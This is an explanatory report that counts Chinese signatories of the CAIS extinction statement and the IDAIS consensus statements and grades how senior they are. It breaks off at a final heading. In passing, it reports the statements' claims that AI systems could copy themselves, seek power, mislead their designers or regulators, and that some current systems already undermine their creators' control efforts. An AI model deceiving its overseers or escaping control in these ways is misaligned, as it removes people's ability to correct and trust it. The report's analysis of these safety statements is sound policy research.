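# How many Chinese scientists signed the international AI safety statements, and how senior they are

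## The statements and what a signature on each one endorses

Since May 2023, scientists working in China have signed several international statements on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published the first, a single sentence about human extinction. Five longer statements came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of closed meetings of Chinese, Western and other scientists that each ended in a signed statement.

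People who follow Chinese AI policy cite these signatories as evidence of whether China's scientific and political elite shares the fear, better known from North American and British researchers, that AI could end in catastrophe. If it does, an agreement between China and the United States on the most dangerous systems looks more feasible. *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, treats the 2025 IDAIS meeting as a sign of "a growing consensus among leading Chinese and international experts" about extreme risks. This is partly a participant's view, because Concordia AI's chief executive signed that year's statement. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, looks for similar signs in remarks by Chinese leaders, including Premier Li Qiang.

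A signature is evidence only that the scientist endorsed that particular statement, and the six statements differ a lot. A scientist who signed only the 2026 statement endorsed a forecast about hackers and a list of defences against engineered pathogens, so it would be a mistake to cite them as someone who fears extinction.

### The CAIS statement

The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023 (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). The statement says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

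A signatory accepts that the risk of extinction is real enough to deserve effort, and that this effort should rank with what the world puts into two other very large dangers. The sentence gives no probability, date, mechanism or remedy, so people who put the chance at one in a thousand can sign it alongside people who expect extinction within ten years. Leaving these details out was probably necessary to get many signatures. A commenter under *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the web forum LessWrong, argued that every added claim raises the odds that someone whose name you want will disagree. The Center for AI Safety's own aim was also modest. According to the preamble of its *Statement on AI Risk*, it wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts and public figures take the most severe risks seriously.

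Signing took little effort, since nobody had to attend a meeting or negotiate a draft. The web page had a submission form, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* explains that staff verified signatories by email or personal contact. The Center sorted them into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The second group includes a US congressman, a climate scientist, a constitutional lawyer and Bill Gates.

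The list also seems to have grown after publication. Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu appear as co-founders of xAI, which Elon Musk did not announce until July 2023. The Center could have updated their titles later, but it seems more likely that it added their names later, because it has not updated other titles. Ilya Sutskever still appears as chief scientist of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman as head of Inflection AI, although both gave up those posts in 2024. Any count of the names on this list therefore needs a date.

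### How the IDAIS meetings produce a statement

Four computer scientists convened the first dialogue in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The series therefore had Chinese leadership from the start, unlike the CAIS statement.

The Safe AI Forum, a US non-profit, runs the dialogues. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop the first meeting and then founded the Forum, at first as a project inside FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced in May 2025 that the Forum had separated from FAR.AI, but another FAR.AI page, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, dates the split to the second half of 2024.

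The Forum takes no funding from corporate AI labs, according to the series' website, IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records philanthropic grants for the dialogues of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The rule covers the Forum's own income, so AI developers can still co-host a meeting. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds its own models, was a partner in 2025.

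IDAIS is by invitation, so its lists, unlike the CAIS one, consist of people the organisers chose to approach. Heide co-wrote *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), which gives organisers of such events advice drawn partly from research on track II diplomacy, meaning unofficial talks between people who do not negotiate for their governments.

The participants discuss the risks, agree on a text and sign it. At several meetings they then presented it to people in power, who in Beijing and Shanghai included senior Chinese officials and company executives. Chinese scientists at those two meetings were signing a text that their government was about to read, which makes their signatures less casual than names entered in a web form.

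A signature does not prove that the signatory attended the meeting. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science) with Bengio, signed the Beijing statement of March 2024, and *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), FAR.AI's announcement, lists Hinton as an attendee. But Concordia AI wrote that a trip to Shanghai in July 2025 appeared to be Hinton's first visit to China. Most likely, Hinton either took part in the Beijing meeting remotely or only signed its statement from abroad. Hinton also signed the Venice statement, but IDAIS does not name Hinton among the scientists who gathered there. Hinton seems to have signed that statement remotely too, though the organisers' accounts do not settle it. Signing and attendance therefore need to be checked separately, including for the Chinese signatories.

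### Ditchley, October 2023

The first meeting goes by two names. It took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, and the organisers later labelled it "IDAIS-Oxford". The statement appeared in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release of 31 October that places the meeting "earlier this month". The IDAIS website now gives 31 October as if it were the date of the event, and the Safe AI Forum's *Our mission* files it under 2024. There was one meeting, one statement and one set of signatures, and a tally that lists Ditchley and Oxford separately counts the same names twice. (Bletchley Park, where the British government opened its AI Safety Summit on 1 November, is a different house.)

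The signatories wrote that they "believe AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Before that sentence, they described the misuse of AI by terrorists, a "serious risk" that future systems escape human control altogether, and the chance that even well-behaved systems disempower existing institutions.

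They called on governments to require registration of models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies, to monitor large data centres, and to impose independent audits. They also wanted governments to define red lines, things that an AI system must never do, and to shut down every copy of a system that crosses one. They said leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments should fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

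FAR.AI's announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), adds that the meeting was meant to help prevent worst cases "including, but not limited to, human extinction", but this is the organiser's wording, which nobody signed.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI printed the statement in English and Chinese, and the Chinese version is stronger in the most important sentence. In it, the signatories believe that AI "will" (将, *jiang*) pose an existential risk to all of humanity in the coming decades, where the English has "may pose". The Chinese is also firmer on regulation, since developers must (必须) prove that their systems will stay within the red lines to win the regulator's approval, while in English they "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that this is so. The warning about escape from human control and the one-third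 spending demand are the same in both versions.

So the Chinese signatories' version was, if anything, stronger than the original. The difference should not carry much weight, though. Believing that AI will pose a risk is still far from predicting extinction, and a translator could easily have dropped the "may" without anyone meaning to strengthen the claim.

### Beijing and Venice, 2024

The Forum held the second dialogue in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 in partnership with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research institute. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that unsafe development or use of AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". It attributes these risks to misuse and to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down a system.

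At Ditchley the scientists had asked for red lines without drawing any. In Beijing they drew five. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions to unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm
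- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it would or could cross one of the other four lines

The signatories put the burden of proof on developers. They also wanted countries to register large training runs and to make access to global markets depend on compliance, and they repeated the demand for a third of R&D spending. On the second day they took the proposal to senior Chinese officials. FAR.AI says the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but it was the host, so its account isn't independent, and no official is on record as endorsing the text.

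The third dialogue was held in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024, in partnership with the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the scientists worked out their statement in the first half of the event and then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state. The strongest claim in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) is that loss of human control or malicious use could lead to "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity", at a time that nobody can predict. The statement does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". The Chinese account from Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), keeps the "could" (可能).

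Most of the Venice text is about institutions. The signatories asked states to treat AI safety as a global public good and to cooperate on it even while they compete over AI capabilities. They proposed emergency preparedness agreements, with incident reporting and "tripwires" that trigger a response. They also proposed that developers of models above set thresholds submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. They proposed research into verification so that one state could check another's claims. The text drops the one-third spending figure and instead calls for funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global AI research spending.

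### Shanghai, July 2025, and London, April 2026

The Shanghai meeting, held from 22 to 25 July 2025, focused on deception by AI. The Forum's partners were the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads. Earlier signatories had mostly written about what AI might do in the future, but the Shanghai signatories asserted that some existing systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and that more advanced ones "may deceive humans and escape our control". Concordia AI reads the change as a sign of greater urgency, which seems right. Signatories also take a greater risk by endorsing a claim about present systems than one about coming decades, because other researchers can check it now. The signatories called for safety assurance from developers, global red lines that outsiders can verify, and research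 into systems that are safe by design.

The fifth dialogue met at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, co-hosted by Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that participants drafted and signed the statement within the three days. The statement is about misuse by non-state actors, from terrorist groups to lone individuals. The signatories forecast that such actors, even with minimal capacity, will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse is "not far behind". They asked governments to harden critical infrastructure, legally require testing and delayed release of dangerous models, and require screening of synthetic DNA orders. They also said the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. The statement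 mentions loss of control once, near the end, as one of the later risks for which the cyber threat should serve as a warning.

Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the English original with an official Chinese translation, and these don't quite match either. Trillions of dollars and millions of lives are at stake in the English, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. The translation lowers one figure and raises the other, which looks like carelessness, so loose translation is the better guess for the Ditchley "will" too.

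### How strong the claims are

| Statement | On extinction | On loss of control | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS, May 2023 | The risk deserves global priority | Nothing | None specific |
| Ditchley, October 2023 | AI "may pose an existential risk" in the coming decades | A "serious risk" with future systems | Registration, audits, a third of R&D for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Unsafe AI may pose "even existential" risks within our lifetimes | A source of those risks, with misuse | Five red lines, registration, a third of R&D for safety |
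| Venice, September 2024 | Nothing; "catastrophic outcomes" instead | Could be catastrophic, as could misuse | Emergency preparedness, safety cases, verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Not the central claim | Some systems already undermine controls; later ones may escape | Safety assurance, verifiable red lines, safe-by-design research |
| London, April 2026 | Nothing | One of several later risks | Cyber and biological defences, testing before release |

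Signatures on the CAIS, Ditchley and Beijing texts are the best evidence of a belief about extinction. Ditchley is the strongest of the three because its signatories state a belief in the first person, give a timeframe and accept burdensome measures on that basis. It is slightly less direct than the CAIS sentence, because "existential" also covers disasters that leave people alive. The Beijing claim is conditional on unsafe development or use, so even an optimist who expects developers to be careful could accept it.

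A signature on the Shanghai statement is the best evidence that a scientist worries about loss of control. Venice is weaker evidence, because a scientist who mainly fears terrorists using AI could comfortably sign it. None of the six statements is purely a policy text, but London comes closest on the risks at issue here. Its signatories endorse a specific forecast about cyberattacks but almost no claims about AI escaping human control.

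The claims about extinction fade after Beijing, and the dangers described are expected sooner, from "the coming decades" in 2023 to "within the next year" in 2026. This does not show that the signatories grew less afraid of extinction, because the Venice text relies on the Beijing red lines, and the London signatories present the cyber threat as an early case of what they had warned about before. The organisers may have picked subjects on which Chinese and Western scientists could agree more easily, or the nearer dangers may have become more pressing. Someone who first signed in Venice or London did not endorse any claim about extinction by doing so.

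## Counting the Chinese names

If "Chinese" means working at an institution in mainland China, 29 people have signed the CAIS statement or at least one of the first four IDAIS statements. Twenty-five signed an IDAIS statement and seven signed the CAIS statement, with three people in both groups. Together they account for 51 signatures. About 22 to 24 of the 29 are scientists.

To check these figures, a reader should take each list as its publisher printed it, note the date, and decide who counts as Chinese before looking at the names. The reader should then count the Chinese signatures on each statement and identify people who signed more than one, so that each person is counted once. Adding up the statement totals without this last step gives 51 Chinese signatories instead of 29.

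### Who counts as Chinese

A count of Chinese signatories can include only people whose listed main affiliation is in mainland China, add people at Hong Kong institutions, or include everyone with a Chinese name or family origin. The mainland rule works best, mostly because the claim people want to test is about China's own elite.

The Ditchley statement has 19 signatories, four of whom worked in mainland China. Counting by name or origin would raise the Chinese total to seven by adding Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Yang-Hui He, a fellow of the London Institute; and Xin Chen, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich. But those three signatures are evidence about opinion among researchers in California, London and Zurich. All three already held those posts when they signed, according to the list that the Center for Human-Compatible AI published in October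 2023. An early list is a better source for this because IDAIS updates people's titles afterwards. For example, Geoffrey Hinton appears on its Beijing list, from March 2024, as a Nobel Prize winner, though he didn't win the prize until October 2024.

Across the first four IDAIS statements, the name rule would raise the total from 25 people to as many as 31. Besides Song, He and Chen, it would add Kwok-Yan Lam and Ong Chen Hui, who both work in Singapore (Ong for a government agency), and perhaps Isabella Duan of the Safe AI Forum. Her uncertain case shows a weakness of the rule, which is that the counter has to guess someone's background from a surname. On the CAIS list, the same rule would add many researchers at American universities and companies, as well as Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister when the statement came out.

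Including Hong Kong doesn't change the IDAIS count, because no signatory had a main post there. Andrew Yao also held a title at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in 2023, but already counts through Tsinghua. Including Hong Kong adds three people to the CAIS count: the philosophers Nathaniel Sharadin, of the University of Hong Kong, and Ahti-Veikko Pietarinen, of Hong Kong Baptist University, and the law scholar Bryan Druzin, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Hong Kong's universities recruit internationally, and these three are foreign academics in philosophy and law, so their signatures are poor evidence of what Chinese AI scientists think.

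Counting by citizenship would exclude Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who helped start the IDAIS series, so it seems badly suited to the question. Tsinghua AIR, the institute Zhang founded, calls Zhang a foreign academician (外籍院士) of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a title for people who are not Chinese citizens. Counting this way would also require knowing the other signatories' citizenship, which the lists don't give.

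The mainland rule needs one exception. IDAIS gives no affiliation for Fu Ying, but she is a former Chinese diplomat and clearly belongs in the count.

### The IDAIS lists

IDAIS (2025) lists the signatories of the first four statements on its website. The table uses those lists and adds two names for Venice from another IDAIS page.

| Statement | Chinese signatories | All signatories | Chinese share |
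|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, 2023 | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| Beijing, 2024 | 13 | 24 | 54% |
| Venice, 2024 | 12 | 33 | 36% |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 15 | 32 | 47% |
| All four | 44 | 108 | 41% |

The share of Chinese names is highest at the two meetings in China, but this is weak evidence of how common concern is among Chinese scientists. The organisers chose whom to invite, and people living in China could more easily travel to Beijing or Shanghai. The totals used to calculate the shares also include the organisers' own staff.

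The 44 Chinese signatures come from 25 people. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed all four statements. Zeng Yi and HongJiang Zhang signed the first three, and Fu Ying and Xue Lan signed the last three. Another five signed two, and fourteen signed only one. Eight of the 25 signed for the first time in Shanghai, so new people were still joining in 2025.

IDAIS changes the order of names between lists, so matching repeat signatories takes some care. Zeng Yi is listed as "Yi Zeng" at Ditchley, and HongJiang Zhang, Wang Zhongyuan and Yang Yaodong also appear in both orders. Matching exact spellings would count these four people as eight. Different people could also be counted as one, because the lists include several unrelated people with the surname Zhang, two with the surname Tian and two with the surname Fu.

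#### Gaps in the published lists

The main disputed signature is Ya-Qin Zhang's on the Venice statement. The list of 31 names under the statement includes neither Zhang nor Dawn Song. But the IDAIS roster on FAR.AI's website, which shows the statements each person signed, lists both as Venice signatories, which would bring the total to 33.

The roster isn't decisive because it seems too inclusive. It also lists Conor McGurk, one of the Safe AI Forum's founders, as a signatory at Ditchley and Beijing, although neither statement's own list includes that name. This is why some counts give Beijing 25 signatories instead of 24.

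Zhang probably did sign in Venice, though. In its account of the meeting, IDAIS names Zhang among the scientists who convened there and reports that the scientists signed the statement. Tobin's New York Times article on the call for global oversight includes a photograph of Zhang with Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the caption describes all four as among the scientists behind the call. It looks much more likely that Zhang was left off the list by accident than that a convener declined to sign. If Zhang did decline, the Venice count drops to 11 of 31 or 32 (depending on whether Song signed) and the overall count drops to 43 signatures, still from 25 people.

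The roster is a poor starting point for a count because it has barely been updated for Shanghai. It tags only Fu Ying as a Shanghai signatory. A count based on it would find 17 Chinese signatories across the series and miss eight.

The count includes only people on the list of signatories. It excludes Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, because he is not on the list, although IDAIS describes him as a prominent attendee in Shanghai. Two of the laboratory's researchers, Lu Chaochao and Fu Jie, are on the list.

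Smaller errors also suggest that someone compiled these lists by hand. The entry for Karine Perset of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, includes a professorship at MIT that looks like a leftover from the entry above. The entry for Edward Tian (Tian Suning) contains an error message from a browser extension. Neither error affects the count, but they make an omission like Zhang's more plausible.

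All the totals exclude the London statement of April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS shows the complete list of signatories only as an image, but its text names Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Both are already among the 25 people counted. Any other Chinese signatories in London could only raise that number, so 25 is a minimum for the whole series.

### The CAIS list

When the statement was launched in May 2023, TechNode reported that three of its more than 370 signatories were Chinese AI experts: Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

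Under the mainland rule, the count was four almost from the start. A copy of the Center for AI Safety's list from 31 May 2023, the day after publication, also includes Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI. TechNode may have left Tse out on purpose, because it was counting AI experts and Tse runs a policy and research organisation.

More names came later. A copy of the Center for AI Safety's list from October 2024 runs to about 690 names, and three of the additions fit the rule:

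- Jianyi Zhang, a professor at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute
- Hengjin Cai, a professor of computer science at Wuhan University
- Hongwei Qin, a research director at SenseTime, a Chinese company best known for facial recognition

Cai is easy to miss because the name appears about 400 entries down the Center's list, under "Other Notable Figures", even though Cai is a professor of computer science.

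Qin is the least certain case of the three. SenseTime began in Hong Kong, but much of its business and research is on the mainland, so it seems more accurate to include Qin.

Alvin Wang Graylin and Hongyi Zhang are also hard to classify. Graylin signed as "China President" of HTC. The job was in China, but HTC is a Taiwanese electronics company, not a mainland one, and Graylin signed as an executive rather than an AI scientist. Zhang signed as a research scientist at ByteDance, the Beijing company that created TikTok. ByteDance also employs researchers in the United States, and the list doesn't give a location. (Li Hang, who signed the Beijing IDAIS statement as ByteDance's head of research, is a safer case, because someone in that job most likely works in China.) Leaving out both Graylin and Zhang gives seven Chinese signatories, or about 1% of the list. Deciding the doubtful cases differently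 could give anywhere from six to nine.

Yao does not appear among the 690 names. The page ends with a "Show More" button, so the list may be incomplete, but the Center put its best-known signatories near the top, with Ya-Qin Zhang ninth, and is unlikely to have put a Turing Award winner at the bottom. Yao therefore almost certainly hadn't signed by October 2024. His absence is only weak evidence that he doubted the risk, because he signed the Ditchley statement five months after the CAIS one came out.

 

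The January 2026 version of the Center for AI Safety's page can also mislead, because it opens with only the first 50 names. Four of those, or 8%, are Chinese under the mainland rule. That share is not representative of the whole list, because the Center placed several of its Chinese signatories near the top.

### Everyone in the combined count

Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi and Brian Tse signed both the CAIS statement and at least one IDAIS statement, so the combined total is 29 people (25 + 7 − 3). The total could be anywhere from 28 to 31, depending on how one counts the doubtful company cases on the CAIS list.

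| Name | Listed institution | IDAIS statements | CAIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Tsinghua University; Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | All four | No |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Tsinghua University | All four (Venice disputed) | Yes |
| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Ditchley, Beijing, Venice | Yes |
| HongJiang Zhang | BAAI | Ditchley, Beijing, Venice | No |
| Fu Ying | None given | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | No |
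| Xue Lan | Tsinghua University | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | No |
| Wang Zhongyuan | BAAI | Beijing, Venice | No |
| Yang Yaodong | Peking University | Beijing, Venice | No |
| Tian Tian | RealAI | Beijing, Shanghai | No |
| He Tianxing | Tsinghua University; Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Venice, Shanghai | No |
| Lu Chaochao | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Venice, Shanghai | No |
| Huang Tiejun | BAAI; Peking University | Beijing | No |
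| Li Hang | ByteDance | Beijing | No |
| Zhang Peng | Zhipu AI | Beijing | No |
| Edward Tian | China Broadband Capital; AsiaInfo | Beijing | No |
| Tang Jie | Zhipu AI; Tsinghua University | Venice | No |
| Yang Chao | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Venice | No |
| Xu Wei | Tsinghua University; Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Shanghai | No |
| Zhu Yibo | StepFun | Shanghai | No |
| Wei Kai | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Shanghai | No |
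| Hu Naying | CAICT | Shanghai | No |
| Gao Qiqi | Fudan University | Shanghai | No |
| Brian Tse | Concordia AI | Shanghai | Yes |
| Fu Jie | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai | No |
| Pan Xudong | Fudan University | Shanghai | No |
| Xianyuan Zhan | Tsinghua University | None | Yes |
| Jianyi Zhang | Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute | None | Yes |
| Hengjin Cai | Wuhan University | None | Yes |
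| Hongwei Qin | SenseTime | None | Yes |

### How many of them are scientists

Not all 25 IDAIS signatories are "Chinese scientists". Fu Ying comes from diplomacy, Edward Tian from business and investment, and Brian Tse from an AI safety organisation. Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi are academics, but they work on governance and international relations. Excluding these five leaves 20.

Two of the 20 may not count as scientists. Zhang Peng signed as founder and chief executive of Zhipu AI, and IDAIS describes Hu Naying as a "senior business executive" at CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry. Leaving both out gives 18. If Zhang is excluded for running a company, Tian Tian and Zhu Yibo, who are listed only as a chief executive and a co-founder, should probably be excluded too, which would leave 16. But many people who run AI companies are also computer scientists, so 18 to 20 seems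 a fair range.

The CAIS list adds four scientists who signed no IDAIS statement: Zhan, Jianyi Zhang, Cai and Qin. That makes 22 to 24 Chinese scientists across both sources.

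## Grading the signatories by seniority

Ten of the 25 people in China who signed an IDAIS statement are very senior by at least one of the measures used here. Six are not senior by any of them, and the other nine are in between.

Seniority could mean scientific rank, access to the state, or power over frontier models (the most advanced AI systems). People often have one of these without the others. For example, a Turing Award winner may have no say in what any company trains, and a start-up founder who makes that decision may never have met a minister. The claim that "senior Chinese scientists signed" is therefore vague unless it specifies the kind of seniority.

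The table shows the grades of the 25 signatories on each measure. CnAISDA in the table is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes that represents China abroad and is its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

| Measure | Top grade | Middle grade | Lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific rank | 3: Turing Award winner or member of a national academy | 9: full professor, or head of an institute or of company research | 13: six junior or mid-career researchers, seven people with no scientific rank listed |
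| Access to the state | 3: former senior office or a national advisory role | 7: senior post at a state institute, or a leading part in CnAISDA | 15: neither |
| Power over frontier models | 4: founder, chief executive, chief scientist or head of research at a company that trains large models | 6: leader or researcher at a state-backed laboratory that trains models | 15: no such job |

Nobody gets the top grade on more than one measure. Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and HongJiang Zhang get it for science; Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi for access to the state; and Zhang Peng, Tang Jie, Li Hang and Zhu Yibo for power over models. This partly depends on how the grades are defined, since a looser definition of access would give Yao a second top grade. None of the four people who signed only the CAIS statement would get a top grade. They are two professors, a research director at SenseTime and a Tsinghua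 researcher.

### The people who carry the claim

**Andrew Yao** is the most eminent scientist on any of the lists. He is China's only Turing Award winner and a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. When he signed at Ditchley in 2023, he ran the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, whose undergraduate "Yao Class" supplies graduates to some of China's leading AI start-ups. IDAIS also lists him under the 2023 statement as dean of Tsinghua's College of AI, but the college only opened in 2024.

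Yao has access to the state, but it is mostly informal. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), mentions a public letter from Xi Jinping praising Yao's scientific work. Xi sent it in June 2024, three months after Yao signed the Beijing statement, so signing evidently hadn't put Yao out of favour. Concordia AI reported that in July 2025 Yao and Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 top officials.

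**Ya-Qin Zhang** ranks close to Yao as a scientist because Zhang is a foreign academician of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and the founding dean of a Tsinghua institute. Zhang was also a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio. As president of Baidu, Zhang had considerable power at a major AI company, but left that job before the IDAIS series began. Zhang has no known state post, and the Chinese government would be unlikely to give one to a foreign citizen.

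**Zeng Yi** is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, but not an academician. Zeng gets the top grade for sitting on the national committee for governing new-generation AI, which Singer and colleagues describe as a high-level body that helps shape policy. Zeng has also briefed the UN Security Council and served on the UN's advisory body on AI. People now often introduce Zeng as head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* still listed Zeng in that post in November 2025. The institute opened only in September 2024, the month of the Venice meeting, so Zeng didn't hold the post when signing the CAIS, Ditchley and Beijing statements.

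**Xue Lan** studies public policy, not computer science. When he signed, he was dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College and head of its Institute for AI International Governance. Singer and colleagues call him an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired an advisory body of the science ministry that published ethical norms for AI in 2021. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, he has lectured at three Politburo study sessions, most recently in 2019 on emergency management. He probably has the best-documented connection to China's leadership of all the signatories, though he can't vouch for the technical claims as Yao can.

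**Fu Ying** is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and few women have risen higher in that ministry. She is the only one of the 25 known to have held such high government office. She had left the ministry long before she first signed an IDAIS statement, in March 2024, and by then led Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which holds regular discussions on AI and national security with American think tanks.

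**HongJiang Zhang, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan** come from the state-backed BAAI. IDAIS lists Zhang as BAAI's founding chairman, Huang as its chairman and Wang as its director. IDAIS updates these titles, so its list for the 2023 Ditchley meeting doesn't show whether Zhang was still chairman then. Zhang is also a foreign member of the US National Academy of Engineering, and Huang is a professor at Peking University. Their standing with the state comes from running BAAI, not from any government office.

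BAAI was closely involved in the first three dialogues, according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, but nobody from BAAI signed in Shanghai. In March 2025, four months before that meeting, the US government put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says the listing doesn't forbid non-commercial contact but is likely to discourage it. An American non-profit runs IDAIS, so the listing may be why BAAI's leaders didn't sign. Or the organisers may simply have invited people from their new local partner, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, instead.

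### Companies, state institutes and junior researchers

The four people with the most power over frontier models each signed one statement, and none was at Ditchley. Two are from Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Zhang Peng, its founder and chief executive, signed in Beijing, and Tang Jie, its chief scientist and a Tsinghua professor, signed in Venice. *Individual Signatories*, the list for a separate appeal called the Global Call for AI Red Lines, describes Tang as the company's founder. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by developers, when they came out in Seoul in May 2024.

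Li Hang signed in Beijing as head of research at ByteDance, and Zhu Yibo signed in Shanghai as a co-founder of StepFun, a start-up that trains large models. Li is the weakest of the four cases because ByteDance is a huge company, and its head of research doesn't necessarily decide which models it trains or releases.

Tian Tian, the chief executive of RealAI, signed twice, but RealAI mainly works on AI security and isn't a leading developer of large models, so Tian Tian gets the lowest grade on all three measures. Edward Tian gets the same grades. This is a little unfair, because he founded an investment firm and chairs a large technology company, and the scheme doesn't measure standing in business.

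Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT, who signed in Shanghai, come closest among the signatories to being serving officials, because CAICT is under the industry ministry. Wei directs its AI institute. Both also chair groups in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that the ministry guides. In December 2024 the alliance published safety commitments signed by 17 Chinese companies, and CAICT has since collected examples of how companies carry them out. So Wei may well have more practical influence over what Chinese developers do about safety than most of the professors who signed. Hu's rank is harder to judge, because Hu's title, "senior business executive", is odd for a research institute and could be a loose translation of a middle-management grade.

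Six signatories are junior or mid-career researchers:

- Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao and Fu Jie, research scientists at the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- He Tianxing, an assistant professor at Tsinghua
- Yang Yaodong, an assistant professor at Peking University, who runs a laboratory there on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend)
- Pan Xudong, an associate professor at Fudan University

They may understand the technical problems better than some of their seniors do, but their signatures shouldn't count towards a claim about China's elite.

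### From four senior figures to a mixed group

All four Chinese signatories at Ditchley were senior. By Shanghai, only a third of them had a top grade on anything.

| Statement | Top grade on at least one measure | Middle grade at best | Lowest grade on all three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, 2023 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Beijing, 2024 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| Venice, 2024 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
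| Shanghai, 2025 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 15 |

Beijing had the most top-grade signatories, although Shanghai had more Chinese signatories overall. Of the eight people who first signed in Shanghai, only Zhu gets a top grade. The others include the two CAICT staff, a vice dean, a professor of international relations and two researchers.

Senior people were still signing. Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Fu and Xue all signed in Shanghai, and Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed again in London in 2026. Of the Ditchley four, only Zeng and HongJiang Zhang are missing from the Shanghai list. The change came mostly from the organisers bringing in more people from lower ranks, including some who work on safety every day. That is a sensible way to run a series of technical meetings, but it makes the growing total a poor guide to how many powerful people agree.

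### The signatories who lead CnAISDA

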